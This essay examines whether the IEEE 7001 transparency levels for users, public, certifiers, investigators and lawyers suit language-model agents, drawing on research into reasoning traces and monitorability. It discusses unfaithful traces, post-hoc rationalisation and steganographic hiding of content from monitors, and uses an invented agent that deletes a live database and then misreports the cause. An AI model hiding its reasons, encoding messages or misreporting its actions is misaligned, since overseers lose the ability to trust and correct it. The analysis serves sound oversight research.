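# Transparency levels for different stakeholders, and whether they fit frontier AI agents

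## AI agents, their reasoning traces and what transparency means

IEEE 7001-2021 is a technical standard for grading how transparent an autonomous system is. The IEEE, an international association of engineers, developed it with robots and earlier kinds of AI in mind. It defines separate levels, from 0 to 5, for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes these levels as measurable and testable, meaning that an assessor can determine which ones a system meets.

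The standard defines transparency broadly, as "the transfer of information from an autonomous system or its designers to a stakeholder" (quoted in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2022). Both a user manual and a recording of what a machine did would count. The higher levels also require the system's reasons. Engineers can supply those for a robot that follows hand-written rules by logging which rule applied at each moment. An AI agent that runs on a language model has no such rules to log, but it does write paragraphs of apparent reasoning before many of its actions, and whoever runs the model can save them. How well the standard fits today's agents depends largely on whether those paragraphs count as the agent's reasons.

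### One task, step by step

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. By itself it cannot open a file or run a program. To make an agent, developers connect the model to tools such as a browser or a terminal and let it work on a task over many steps. They connect it through ordinary code, called a scaffold, which builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how a scaffold may use a template to combine the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and material from the tools.

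Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a failing test of the checkout page. The scaffold places this request below the system prompt and sends both to the model. The model first writes a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model produces before it answers or acts. This trace contains a guess that old orders have cluttered the test database, and a plan to check the settings and then clear the data. Next the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, here for the contents of the settings file. The scaffold detects the format, fetches the file and adds its contents to the prompt.

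The model receives everything so far plus the new material, and writes again. In the second part of its trace, it writes "this is the test database, safe to reset", then makes a second tool call with the command that empties the database. The scaffold runs the command, and the tool result shows that 41,200 rows were deleted. The model runs the test, which passes, and ends by telling the programmer that leftover test data had caused the problem.

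The settings file pointed to the live database, so the shop has lost its order history. This example is invented, but Ezell and colleagues mention a real case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer altered it until it became unusable.

A careful operator would have kept an activity log of all this, with time-stamped inputs and outputs for the model, the scaffold and the tools. The entries differ in what they can establish.

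| Entry | Where it comes from | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Scaffold | The text that the model received |
| Reasoning trace | Model | That the model wrote these words at this point |
| Tool call | Model, then scaffold | The command that the scaffold ran |
| Tool result | Tool | What the tool returned, whether or not it was true |
| Closing message | Model | What the programmer read |

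The deletion command, the row count and the times are recorded facts about events. The trace and the closing message are text the model wrote about its situation and itself. It is a fact that the model wrote them, but their content is closer to testimony. Some of this testimony is easy to check. The model wrote "This is the test database", and the settings file a few lines further up in the log shows that this was false. The model's stated reason for clearing the data, that old orders were in the way, can't be checked like this because the log holds no independent record of why the model issued the command. That reason is the one point on which the standard's higher levels require more than a recording of events, and the log's only evidence for it is the model's own account.

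To produce each token, a model runs its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps of computation it can carry out at once. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can get around this limit by writing down a partial result, taking that text in again as input, and continuing for as many steps as the problem needs. A reasoning trace can therefore serve as working memory, and on a hard problem at least some of the necessary computation probably passes through it. But each token still comes out of a long computation, and the text shows only the result.

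Outsiders often do not get to read the trace itself, either. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available material into four tiers by its distance from the computation. From closest to furthest, these are the activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs), the raw trace, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation shown in an interface or a report. Each step away can lose information. A summary may drop the hedges and changes of mind in a raw trace, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If the shop's agent had written that the database was *probably* the test one although its name looked odd, a summary could easily have presented this as confirmed.

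A self-explanation is the account a model gives when someone asks about the model's behaviour. The model writes it in response to the question, so a programmer who asks "why did you delete my orders?" gets new text rather than the reasoning trace from the deletion.

### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Legibility is how easily a human can read and follow a trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) contains a scheme for grading it from 0 to 4. The grader has to imagine a typical person reading without tools, in the language of the original prompt. The grade does not depend on whether the reasoning is good or consistent with the final answer. Some traces would score poorly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on a misaligned agent in which the company printed "plain-language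 interpretations" beside the original traces, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace or an explanation reports what produced the answer or action. Nobody can judge it from the text alone, because it depends on how the text relates to the computation. Li and colleagues count a reasoning step as faithful only if the network's activations encode the step's content and that encoding contributes causally to the output.

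A reasoning trace can be easy to read and still leave out what decided the agent's choice. For example, a company might ask an agent to choose between two software libraries, A and B, in a prompt that mentions that the head of engineering likes B. In its trace, the agent compares speed, licences and quality of documentation in clear English, and chooses B. Someone then deletes the remark about the head of engineering and runs the task twenty more times, and the agent picks A every time. This shows that the remark decided the original choice, although the agent never mentioned it in the trace.

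Davies and Bearman would class this as post-hoc rationalisation, in which the model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. They describe two other ways for a trace to be unfaithful. A model may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, even though the words do not reflect what it computes. Or it may hide content in its choice and order of words, known as steganography, so that an ordinary reader sees one meaning and the model uses another. Each needs a different test. Deleting a remark from the prompt can expose a rationalisation but would do little to detect a hidden code. To test for a code, researchers reword the trace and check whether the model's performance drops.

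Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a system is doing, or will do, from its traces, actions and other evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction from the British government's AI Security Institute, also includes how well the observer can tell whether the system is functioning as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), also at the institute, focus in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* on how reliably a monitor can catch an agent misbehaving. Developers now commonly use a second language model as the observer, which reviews the agent's actions, its trace or both.

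None of this strictly requires a faithful trace. For example, an agent that decides refund requests for an airline could approve 97% of them when its trace emphasizes the customer's long membership. Experimenters then vary the membership dates and find that they make no difference. The model is actually responding to the customer's politeness, which leads it both to approve the request and to mention membership. A supervisor who reads the traces before the money goes out can still predict almost every approval and stop the ones she objects to, even though the traces are wrong about the cause. But she would get other questions wrong, such as whether a rude customer who has been a member for twenty years will get a refund.

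Li and colleagues also found a gap between the two properties in real models. In one experiment, they gave a jury of three language models the code, the trace, the answer and the reference answer, and had it judge an analysis of possible security flaws. For one of the models studied, the jury's verdict matched the human label in 42% of cases, while always giving the most common label would have matched in 53%. In one case, the model had argued that a certain character in a string would make a program run out of reserved memory. All three jurors accepted this, but the human reviewers rejected it as technically wrong. Faithfulness would not have helped, since the jury had the relevant facts and could not use them.

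In their other experiment, a monitor correctly identified the cases in which a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, although seven analyses of the network's internals did not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. In a sense, monitoring succeeded without proof that the trace was faithful. But a simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the test did not show that the trace added anything. How much a trace helps depends on who reads it and what they are looking for. In another setting, researchers at OpenAI report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a weak monitor of a strong agent did better with access to the trace.

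### Who needs to know what

The people dealing with the shop's lost orders need different information. The programmer, who is the user here, needs to know right away which database is empty, whether a backup exists and whether the agent is still running. A sentence or two about the cause is enough for him, as long as it is true. The full log would help him little that afternoon.

A certifier has to judge the whole system, and she can learn little from one deletion about how often the agent runs a destructive command without asking, whether the scaffold requires approval first, or whether the log keeps what it should. She needs many test runs and the design documents, preferably from before anyone installed the agent in a shop. AISI similarly divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident.

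Only the investigator wants every line of the record. Ezell and colleagues say investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. They also sort possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, any of which could explain the shop's accident. The scaffold may have cut long files short, so that the line naming the live database never reached the model, which would be a system factor. The programmer may have given the agent a password with far more power than the task required, which would be a contextual factor. Or the line may have reached the model and the model misread it, which would be a cognitive error.

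The investigator can use the log and the documentation to determine whether the line reached the model and what the password allowed. She would find it harder to establish whether the model misread the line. The trace suggests that it did, because the model wrote that this was the test database. If the trace faithfully reflects the model's reasoning, the investigator has found the immediate cause. Otherwise, the sentence is plausible but does not establish the cause, and the shop's owner may spend money on clearer database names that would not have prevented the command.

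### Four views of the levels

There are four main views on whether the standard's levels carry over to such agents:

- The levels apply as written, because they call for properties that an assessor can demonstrate, and an agent with a complete log and a command of plain language can demonstrate a good many of them.
- Traces are not a record of reasons, so however legible they are, they cannot satisfy a level that requires reasons.
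- Traces can count under stated conditions, since reading them is, as researchers from several AI companies and institutes argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), an imperfect and possibly fragile form of oversight that nevertheless shows promise.
- The grades should measure how much outsiders can inspect and test for themselves, instead of what an agent or its developer tells them.

Much of the disagreement is factual. If traces seldom leave out what drove an answer, the first view is much stronger. If they often do, an assessor needs either conditions on their use or another kind of evidence. The answer may also change from one model to the next, so a transparency level assigned to an agent this year might not hold for its successor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through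 their traces as they grow more intelligent. It bases this on two measures that OpenAI itself considers imperfect: how well a model reasons without a trace, and how far it can control what its trace contains. Taylor and colleagues, who test frontier models before release, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The views also differ on whether an agent can give a user a true answer about its own behaviour, whether investigators can reconstruct an accident without a reliable account of the agent's reasons, and how much a certifier, regulator or court could check without relying on the developer's claims.

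## The IEEE 7001 levels for each stakeholder group

All four views concern the same requirements, which a working group under the roboticist Alan Winfield drafted. The IEEE authorised the project in December 2016, approved the finished standard on 8 December 2021 and published it on 4 March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). Adoption is voluntary. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) quotes the passage on the standard's intended readers, which covers designers who want to make a system transparent and those who have to, presumably because a customer or a regulator insists.

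IEEE 7001 covers cars, care robots, chatbots and programs that suggest medical diagnoses. It includes systems that use machine learning, together with their training data, and emphasizes systems that could harm someone's body, mind, finances or reputation. It defines an autonomous system as anything that can make decisions itself in response to some input, with more or less human involvement, so the shop's coding agent qualifies. The standard excludes transparency of one system to another, so an agent doesn't get a higher level for being easy for a second language model to read when monitoring it.

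The standard specifies what must be present at each level, but not how to build a transparent system. IEEE expects narrower standards, such as those for vehicles or healthcare, to fill in the details later.

### Honest, and relevant to the causes

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the draft, defines transparency as the transfer of information to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form and at a level of abstraction that are meaningful to the person who receives it.

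An explanation can meet either of the first two conditions without meeting the other. Suppose a lender's software turns down a loan because of the applicant's postcode. An explanation that her income was too low would be relevant in kind but false. An explanation that the software compared her application with the lender's criteria would be true but wouldn't show why she was refused. Only an explanation that mentions the postcode meets both conditions. A true list of twenty facts about her, with the postcode somewhere in the middle, would be harder to judge.

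Winfield and colleagues use "honest" to mean that the information is neither false nor deceptive. Schor and colleagues quote a later draft that uses "truthful" instead. Under either wording, an explanation that gives the wrong cause fails the definition, even if the designers sincerely believe it.

The draft also defines explainability as the extent to which non-experts can access a system's internal state and decision-making. Explainability is the part of transparency that ordinary users can use, and the levels for users are mostly about it.

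### The levels for users and investigators

On every group's scale, level 0 means no transparency. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time already had or could easily add. It deliberately set levels 2 and above beyond normal practice, and some of their requirements depend on techniques that were still being researched.

The table below is based on those of Winfield and colleagues, which abridge the draft and cover only robots. Actuators are the motors and other parts a robot uses to act.

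| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
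| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the previous action in text or speech | Level 2, with the log in an existing open or industry format and with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | A "what would you do if ...?" function | Level 3, plus the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Level 4, plus tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The August 2021 draft of the standard describes the user levels in terms less tied to robots. Schor and colleagues worked from this draft and found no significant change, for their purposes, between it and the published text. In the draft, level 3 is a way to get a brief and immediate explanation of the system's most recent activity, and level 4 is a way to get one for its activity in a given situation. The draft also defines level 5, as a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context. *A Scoresheet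 for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarises the published user levels in much the same way. None of these levels requires a physical body, so the user scale transfers to software fairly easily. In the investigators' column, "sensor inputs" and "actuator outputs" would presumably become whatever the software receives and sends.

Unlike the investigators' levels, the users' levels are not cumulative. A designer who offers an interactive guide may omit the manual, and a system could answer "why" questions without providing either. An assessor therefore lists every user level a system meets ("1, 2") but needs only one number for investigators.

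The cumulative rule can be harsh. A manufacturer that logs the reason for every decision its robot makes, but in its own format, can get no further than level 2, because level 3 requires an existing open or industry standard format. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that in 2021 no such format existed for robots in general, although one existed for cars.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner crosses a hospital corridor and trips a nurse. At level 1 of the investigators' scale, the investigator can watch a recording of the corridor. At level 2 she can also see that the bump sensor registered nothing until 14:03:07, that nobody had pressed a button, and that both wheels were turning at full speed. Level 3 adds the decision the robot was carrying out, "return to charging dock", in a format that other investigators' software can read. At level 4 the log also includes the reason for that decision,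 which is that the battery had fallen to 12% and the robot returns to its dock below 15%. At level 5 she gets a program that draws the route and the decisions on a floor plan.

Level 4 adds the reasons for events to the record of what happened. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* presents this as a lesson from driverless cars, whose simple event data recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. Level 4 also requires the most access. Winfield and colleagues point out that the logger would have to reach processes inside the robot's control system that outside programmers can't normally access.

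In a robot with hand-written rules, the log entry can be very simple. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open format for such logs, with one field for a four-character decision code followed by a line of text giving the reason. This field is optional, so a robot could keep a log in the proper format, as level 3 requires, and never record a reason.

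### The levels for the public, certifiers and lawyers

Winfield and colleagues do not tabulate the other three scales, but their discussion and worked examples show what the lower and middle levels contain.

For the public, level 1 comes from an earlier proposal for a "Turing Red Flag" law. People should be unlikely to mistake an autonomous system for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. Level 2 adds information about data collection, since a robot's camera may record passers-by who never agreed to use the robot. This can mean visible signs of where the sensors are and a public notice about what data the robot stores and why. The paper also calls for panel debates, science cafés and good documentaries, which are worthwhile but aren't properties of the robot itself.

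Certifiers need evidence of verification, which checks whether the system was built correctly, and validation, which checks whether it suits its job. Lower levels require documents that show how the developer did both, including at least a technical specification. In the worked examples, a system reaches level 2 when certifiers can get descriptions of it and of how the developer validated it, and level 3 when they also get a high-level model or simulation. Higher levels may require the source code and whatever else a certifier needs to repeat the tests, such as metrics and benchmarks. For a system that learns, this includes information about where its training data came from and what it contains.

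Lawyers and expert witnesses can use what the other groups receive, and they particularly need to be able to interpret the investigators' findings. Their own levels are mostly about the company:

- Level 1 is certified quality management, for example to the international standard ISO 9001.
- Level 2 is an ethical risk assessment that lawyers can see.
- Level 3 is a working process of ethical governance.
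- Level 4 is a complete audit trail for all of these.

The levels therefore require reasons for a particular action in only a few places. Users must receive them from level 3 up, and investigators from level 4 up. The public's first two levels don't require them, and neither do the four levels for lawyers described above or most of what certifiers receive. A developer could therefore earn respectable grades for a system whose reasons nobody knows. The grades would be correct, but a lawyer with a level 4 audit trail might still not know why the system acted as it did unless the investigator had found out.

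### How an assessor tests a level

The working group defined each level as a property that a system either has or lacks, because transparency, unlike energy consumption, can't be measured with a meter. For a given stakeholder group and level, the assessor decides only whether the property is demonstrably present, and does not grade its quality or award half levels. Designers choose how to provide the property.

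This works well for some levels. For example, two assessors who look at the same log should agree on whether it has time stamps.

In the August 2021 draft, level 1 for users is "accessible information" about how a system works. In autumn 2021 Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems, then interviewed 22 of them about a single level each. Each interview used one of two scenarios from the standard's appendices, content moderation on a video site or credit scoring. A software engineer with thirty years' experience could not say yes or no to whether he had provided accessible information without knowing who the users were, what they wanted to know and whether any of them had a disability. Another participant, who was shown level 3, asked how detailed the explanation had to be.

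Of the 22, four thought the level they saw was appropriate for the scenario, eleven thought it was appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not think it was appropriate. One objection in the credit scenario was that a rejected applicant mainly wants to know what to do next, and that an explanation that leaves this out is just the company justifying itself.

The interviews were short video calls, mostly with people who did not use standards for this kind of work, and a trained assessor with the full document would presumably do better. But designers are among the standard's intended readers, and over half of those interviewed found that the levels lacked the information they would need to implement them.

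The survey also casts some doubt on the order of the levels, since each is generally supposed to be harder to reach than the one before. Sixteen of the 32 respondents who rated level 2 (interactive training material) called it difficult to provide, compared with 11 of the 31 who rated level 3 (an explanation of the most recent activity). Level 5 was by far the hardest, with 26 of 32 calling it difficult.

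A bigger problem is that a system can have a "why" function that gives the wrong answer. Winikoff and colleagues looked at another example from the standard's appendices, a medical diagnosis AI that is meant to provide levels 1 to 4 for clinicians. For explanations, the assessment requires interactive information on how the system functions and the ability to ask it "why" and "what if". The definition of transparency rules out false information, so a system that invents explanations should not pass, but the assessment doesn't check whether an explanation matches the actual reason.

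In their own trial, the researchers asked ChatGPT for an itinerary for Wellington and then asked why it had not recommended a particular gelato café. ChatGPT replied with four reasons to visit the café. It would pass a test of whether users can ask such a question and get a fluent reply. But the reply did not address the question, and the researchers had no information on what, if anything, ensured that ChatGPT's explanations reflected the real reasons for its output.

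Winikoff and colleagues suggest a test that an assessor could add. The assessor would find two cases in which the system behaves differently, ask it to explain one, and check whether the explanation mentions anything that differs between the cases. If the lender's software refuses one applicant "because her income is £31,000" but accepts another with exactly the same income, the stated reason can't fully explain the refusal. The test can expose a bad explanation, but passing it would not prove an explanation right, since the software might name a difference that didn't affect the decision.

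### What counts as compliance

The minimum for compliance is very low. A system only has to reach level 1 for one stakeholder group, so a robot with an adequate manual and no other transparency measure would comply. A high level for one group creates no expectation about the others. Winfield and colleagues say that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading, and they want people to report the full System Transparency Assessment instead, with the levels for every group and the evidence for each.

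IEEE 7001 also doesn't set a required level. Designers are supposed to decide how much transparency a system needs by carrying out an ethical risk assessment, which covers the ways the system could harm people, including psychological harm and loss of privacy as well as injury. The paper recommends the method in BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. Broadly, the more harm a failure could do, the higher the levels should be. No formula converts hazards into levels, so two competent teams could presumably look at the same hazards and choose different levels.

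### A robot teddy bear and a hospital vacuum cleaner

Winfield and colleagues use two invented products as examples. RoboTED is a teddy bear for children that connects to the internet over WiFi. It talks using a chatbot in the cloud, recognises faces with its camera eyes, and can shuffle and crawl.

The risk assessment for RoboTED found two physical hazards, a person tripping over the bear and the batteries overheating. The psychological hazards were more unusual: a child might become addicted to the bear or believe that it cares for them, and both the child and the parents might trust it too much. Hackers might also gain access, and personal data such as images and voice clips might leak. The original design had no event log, which would have made an accident almost impossible to investigate, so the designers were told to add an event data recorder. The transparency assessment assumes that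 they did.

The second product is a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals, clinics and care homes, which the fictional company nextVac has not yet built. The company visits healthcare sites, writes down the levels that the new machine should reach, and drafts a design. It then runs an ethical risk assessment on the draft and repeats the process until the design is feasible and deals with the risks. The standard calls this use of the levels a System Transparency Specification.

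| Stakeholder group | RoboTED: levels met | Vacuum cleaner: levels required |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual for parents that covers the risks, and an interactive online guide | 1 and 2: a manual for use and maintenance, and an interactive online guide |
| Public | 1: the bear announces that it is a robot when it starts or wakes | 1 and 2: an obvious machine, with lights and sounds, visible sensors and a public notice about data |
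| Certifiers | 2: a toy safety certificate, and descriptions of the system and its validation | 3: safety certification, the same kind of descriptions, and a simulation |
| Investigators | 2: a time-stamped log | 3: a log that includes high-level decisions |
| Lawyers | 2: an ethical risk assessment | 4: certified quality management, risk assessment, ethical governance and full audit trails |

The vacuum cleaner has the higher level for four of the five groups, although it cannot talk, but the two columns show different kinds of information. RoboTED's levels show how much transparency the bear has, not whether that is enough. For the public, for example, it reaches only level 1, so a visiting child learns that the bear is a robot but not necessarily that its eyes are cameras, even though the risk assessment had named weak privacy as a hazard. A parent or a regulator would have to notice that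 gap and object.

NextVac chose its transparency levels and has to justify them, including why it went no higher. Users do not get "why" and "what if" functions because the cleaner does only a limited number of things and indicates which with lights and sounds, so it needs no complex interface. For investigators, nextVac requires a record of decisions but not of the reasons for them, on the grounds that the cleaner has a limited number of behaviours and does not learn.

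The argument is fairly convincing for this machine. In the corridor accident above, an investigator who saw "return to charging dock" in the log and knew the battery was at 12% would hardly need a separate entry for the reason, since it would probably be in the manual.

The justification for leaving reasons out of nextVac's log would not work for the teddy bear. If RoboTED said something that frightened a child, a level 2 log could show what the child had said, what the bear had answered and when. But RoboTED has no short list of behaviours from which to work out why the chatbot chose those words. The same goes for an agent with terminal access, which can run any command its permissions allow. Its developer might have other grounds for leaving the reasons out of the log, such as doubt that anyone can record them accurately.

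## The case for applying the levels to agents as written

Supporters of applying the levels to agents unchanged claim that an assessor can already go through the five scales for an agent, record what is present and what is missing, and produce something useful. This claim doesn't depend on reasoning traces being reliable. If nobody can record the agent's reasons, the agent stays below level 4 for investigators, and readers of the assessment can see that.

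### Why agents fit the standard

IEEE's standard *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021) covers chatbots as well as robots. Its scope statement includes indirect harm, such as strangers gaining access to confidential data, which is a serious risk for an agent that holds a company's passwords. It also includes interactions between subsystems within one autonomous system. This suits an agent well, because its model, scaffold and tools constantly pass text to each other. One such interaction would be the shop's scaffold cutting the settings file short before the model received it.

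Winfield and colleagues wanted definitions that would work both for systems that follow programmed rules and for systems that learn, so they left the method to the designer. The reasons required at level 4 for investigators don't have to be rules. If a developer found a trustworthy way to read those reasons from a neural network's activations, its agents could meet the requirement without any change to IEEE's wording.

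The upper levels are deliberately demanding, so agents' falling short of them is not an argument against them either. A buyer would learn little from a standard that every product passed.

Winfield and colleagues argue that systems that learn are worth assessing even if they do badly, because an assessment is especially valuable when it exposes gaps in such systems. Suppose the owner of the shop is choosing between two coding agents, and both vendors promise "full transparency". One agent reaches level 2 for investigators and the other reaches level 1. From these levels, she knows that after an accident the first agent's log would show which commands ran and when, while the second would leave her with little more than a recording to play back. Neither would give her a recorded reason. She might therefore keep both away from the live database, a decision she can make without any theory of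 what goes on inside the model.

### What the working group left open

The working group tried to allow for advances in the near and medium term, such as better explanations of machine learning. It left out long-term possibilities such as artificial general intelligence and machine consciousness, reasoning that IEEE could update the standard when necessary. Today's agents don't fit neatly into either category, because they are far more general than a care robot but run on deep neural networks, which the group discussed.

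Winfield and colleagues regard those networks as a challenge to explainability at least, though not necessarily to transparency. This distinction fits their definitions, under which a developer provides transparency by handing over logs, test results and details of the training data, even if no ordinary user can find out why the network did something. They admit that some techniques were not ready in 2021, including those for answering non-experts' "why" and "what if" questions and the more demanding kinds of verification for systems that learn.

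The group also discussed whether a raw log is enough or people need an explanation. An explanation puts events in context, but it is the system's own interpretation and can add errors that aren't in the log. The levels make this choice partly unnecessary, because users get explanations, while investigators get a log first and reasons only at level 4.

For a robot with hand-written rules, the choice matters less because the logged rule is also the explanation. In the shop's case, the explanation didn't match the log, which recorded the deletion, because the agent wrongly blamed leftover test data in its closing message. A saved reasoning trace is harder to classify because it is both a log entry and the system's interpretation of what is happening. The working group left no rule for this, so an assessor who uses the levels as written has to decide how to treat it.

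Two other worries on the group's list apply fairly strongly to agents. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model, so a "why" function could do harm even if its answers were mostly true. Transparency can also conflict with security and privacy. The shop agent's full log might well include the database password and customers' addresses, which a developer would need to protect before sharing the log. The paper leaves such trade-offs to the ethical risk assessment.

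### The missing version for agents

IEEE expected narrower standards to follow under the "umbrella" of the general one, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on. Each would use the general definitions and make them precise for its own field. Winfield and colleagues wrote that the development of these narrower standards would be one sign that the general standard had succeeded.

A branch for agents could define a "high-level decision" as, for example, any tool call that changes something outside the agent's own workspace. It could also name a log format, which investigators' level 3 requires, and state what evidence a developer must give to show that a "why" function works.

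Nobody appears to have started one. The working group's page at IEEE shows no active projects. IEEE Vehicular Technology Society's *RTSC and VTITS Published Standards*, a list from one of the standard's sponsors, contained only the original document as of July 2026, with an expiry date of 31 December 2031. IEEE's portfolio of AI standards does include offshoots of related standards on fail-safe design, human well-being and emulated empathy. IEEE published the emulated empathy offshoot, which covers general-purpose AI "partners", in 2026. By the authors' own indicator, the umbrella design has not succeeded so far.

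In March 2026, IEEE approved a separate project on agents, P7022. IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the project, which covers software that companies use in areas such as finance, human resources and customer service. The planned standard would require "prompt-to-action traceability", meaning that someone can trace how an instruction led to what the agent did, and would count trace logs as evidence of conformity. It would also define ways for agents to fail, such as inappropriate tool use. This could help investigators a lot, but P7022 comes from a different committee, and its scope statement does not mention separate levels for stakeholder groups. The scope also excludes controls on multi-step autonomous planning.

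Another project, P2976, would set requirements a system must meet to count as explainable. It was still unfinished in October 2025, according to IEEE's *NesCom recommendations* (2025).

The original authors have not published an agent version either, as far as public records show. Winfield's 2022 draft log format puts part of the investigators' scale into practice, but for social robots. Eleanor Watson, another of the authors, co-wrote a book on agents with Ali Hessami, *Safer Agentic AI*, which has a chapter on transparency and interpretability. *A Blueprint for Safer Agentic AI Adoption*, an article from the book's publisher, Kogan Page, points companies to a standards body's guidance, IEEE P3394, which covers how language-model agents communicate with people and with each other.

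The closest thing to a version of IEEE 7001 for agents may come from outside IEEE. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) cite the standard as treating transparency as measurable and testable, and propose a "Minimal Explanation Packet" that an agent's operator would keep for each outcome. The packet would contain a plan summary, each tool's inputs and outputs, digital fingerprints of the evidence so that auditors could detect later changes, and information on policies and fairness. They treat faithfulness and auditability as separate goals, so a complete packet would not by itself show that an explanation is true. Their paper is a survey, and they have not tried the packet on deployed systems or with users.

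### Fluent answers and the word "honest"

A low level exposes a gap only if systems with the same gap can't score higher, and the levels are weakest on this point. In 2021 a "why did you just do that?" function was beyond the state of the art in robotics. Now almost any agent that runs on a chat model will answer the question fluently, with no extra work from its developer. If level 3 for users requires only an answer, such an agent reaches it even when its answers are false.

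Defenders of the standard can reply that its definition of transparency requires honesty and applies at every level. The "explanation" at level 3 must then be honest, and a function that invents reasons doesn't provide one. On this view, an assessor who accepted invented reasons would be applying the standard carelessly, so the objection doesn't show a flaw in the standard itself.

That is probably the right way to read the definition, but an assessor also needs a way to apply it, and the yes-or-no test for each level doesn't provide one. Honesty is a condition for passing, yet no one is assigned to check it. In the paper's worked examples, most of the evidence shows that something exists, such as a manual, a log or a certificate. Neither the teddy bear nor the vacuum cleaner has a "why" function, so the paper never shows an assessor deciding whether a machine's explanation is honest. The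 medical diagnosis AI in the standard's appendices does have a "why" function, but Winikoff and colleagues pointed out that its assessment doesn't check the answers.

This did little harm for the robots the working group mostly had in mind. An assessor can check a manual by watching the robot. If a "why" function reads back the rule that the robot logged, its answer is as accurate as the log. So the existence of the function was fairly good evidence that its answers were true. That inference fails for a language model, because the model can produce a convincing answer without using any record of its reasons.

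The certifiers' scale does not fill the gap, because it is independent of the users' scale. Certifiers at the higher levels can get what they need to repeat the developer's tests, and those tests could cover the "why" function. But an agent could have level 3 for users and only level 1 for certifiers, and the low certifier grade would not cast doubt on the user grade.

An assessor could instead be strict, and withhold level 3 until the developer demonstrates that the agent's explanations are true. Many agents would presumably fail, which is the sort of gap the levels were meant to expose. But the assessor would still have to decide how often the explanations must be true. Suppose the developer tests the agent on 100 cases where the real cause is known, and the agent names it in 93. The definition makes no allowance for the other seven, and a yes-or-no test can't record a score of 93%. If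 one invented reason is enough to fail, most human experts would fail too. If it isn't, each assessor has to choose a threshold, and two assessors could give the same agent different levels.

### The explainability scoresheet of 2025

Winikoff and colleagues modelled their scoresheet on IEEE 7001 but limited it to explainability. The scoresheet's main addition is an entry for veracity, where the assessor rates the reliability of the system's explanations as low or high and records what the developer did to make them reliable. Winikoff and colleagues argue that an invented explanation can be worse than none because it misleads people.

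| | IEEE 7001 | Scoresheet |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Transparency in general, including notices to bystanders and evidence for certifiers | Explainability only |
| Stakeholders | A separate scale for each of five groups | One sheet for everyone |
| Truth of explanations | Part of the definition, without a test of its own | Rated low or high, with the grounds |
| Event data recorder | Required for investigators | Not required |
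| Questions a system might answer | "Why" and "what if" | Also "why not", "why this instead of that", and what would have to change to get another result |

A system earns a high rating most easily if its explanations come directly from the part that makes the decisions, or from a log of what it did and considered. If a separate model produces the explanations, the developer has to show that they match how the system made its decisions. One way is to change the factor an explanation cites in a test scenario and see whether the behaviour changes.

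The researchers tried the scoresheet on six systems, including a service robot that plans tasks such as bringing someone a coffee with sugar. The robot's explanations were reliable because it logs what it did and why, but a developer had to put each one together by hand. ChatGPT's explanations were unreliable, as with the gelato café, but it answered a wider range of questions than the researchers had expected. On IEEE's scale for users, ChatGPT would probably look more transparent than the robot, since it can answer "why" questions itself.

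An agent's self-explanation doesn't fit either of the scoresheet's routes very well. Although the same network chooses the action and writes the explanation, the explanation is new text and need not draw on whatever produced the action. The shared network is therefore not enough reason for a high rating, and it makes sense to test the explanation as if a separate model had written it.

Winikoff and colleagues dropped the stakeholder groups because earlier interviews by other researchers found that people take on different roles at different times. That is realistic, since the programmer at the shop was a user when the orders disappeared and may have been the investigator by the evening. An assessor still has to consider stakeholder groups, though, because judging whether explanations are adequate requires first identifying who needs the explanations and for what.

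Dropping the recorder is harder to defend for agents, because an agent's log is the best check on its explanations. The researchers are right that a system can explain itself without a recorder, which is why they left it out, but explanations drawn from a log count as reliable on the scoresheet itself.

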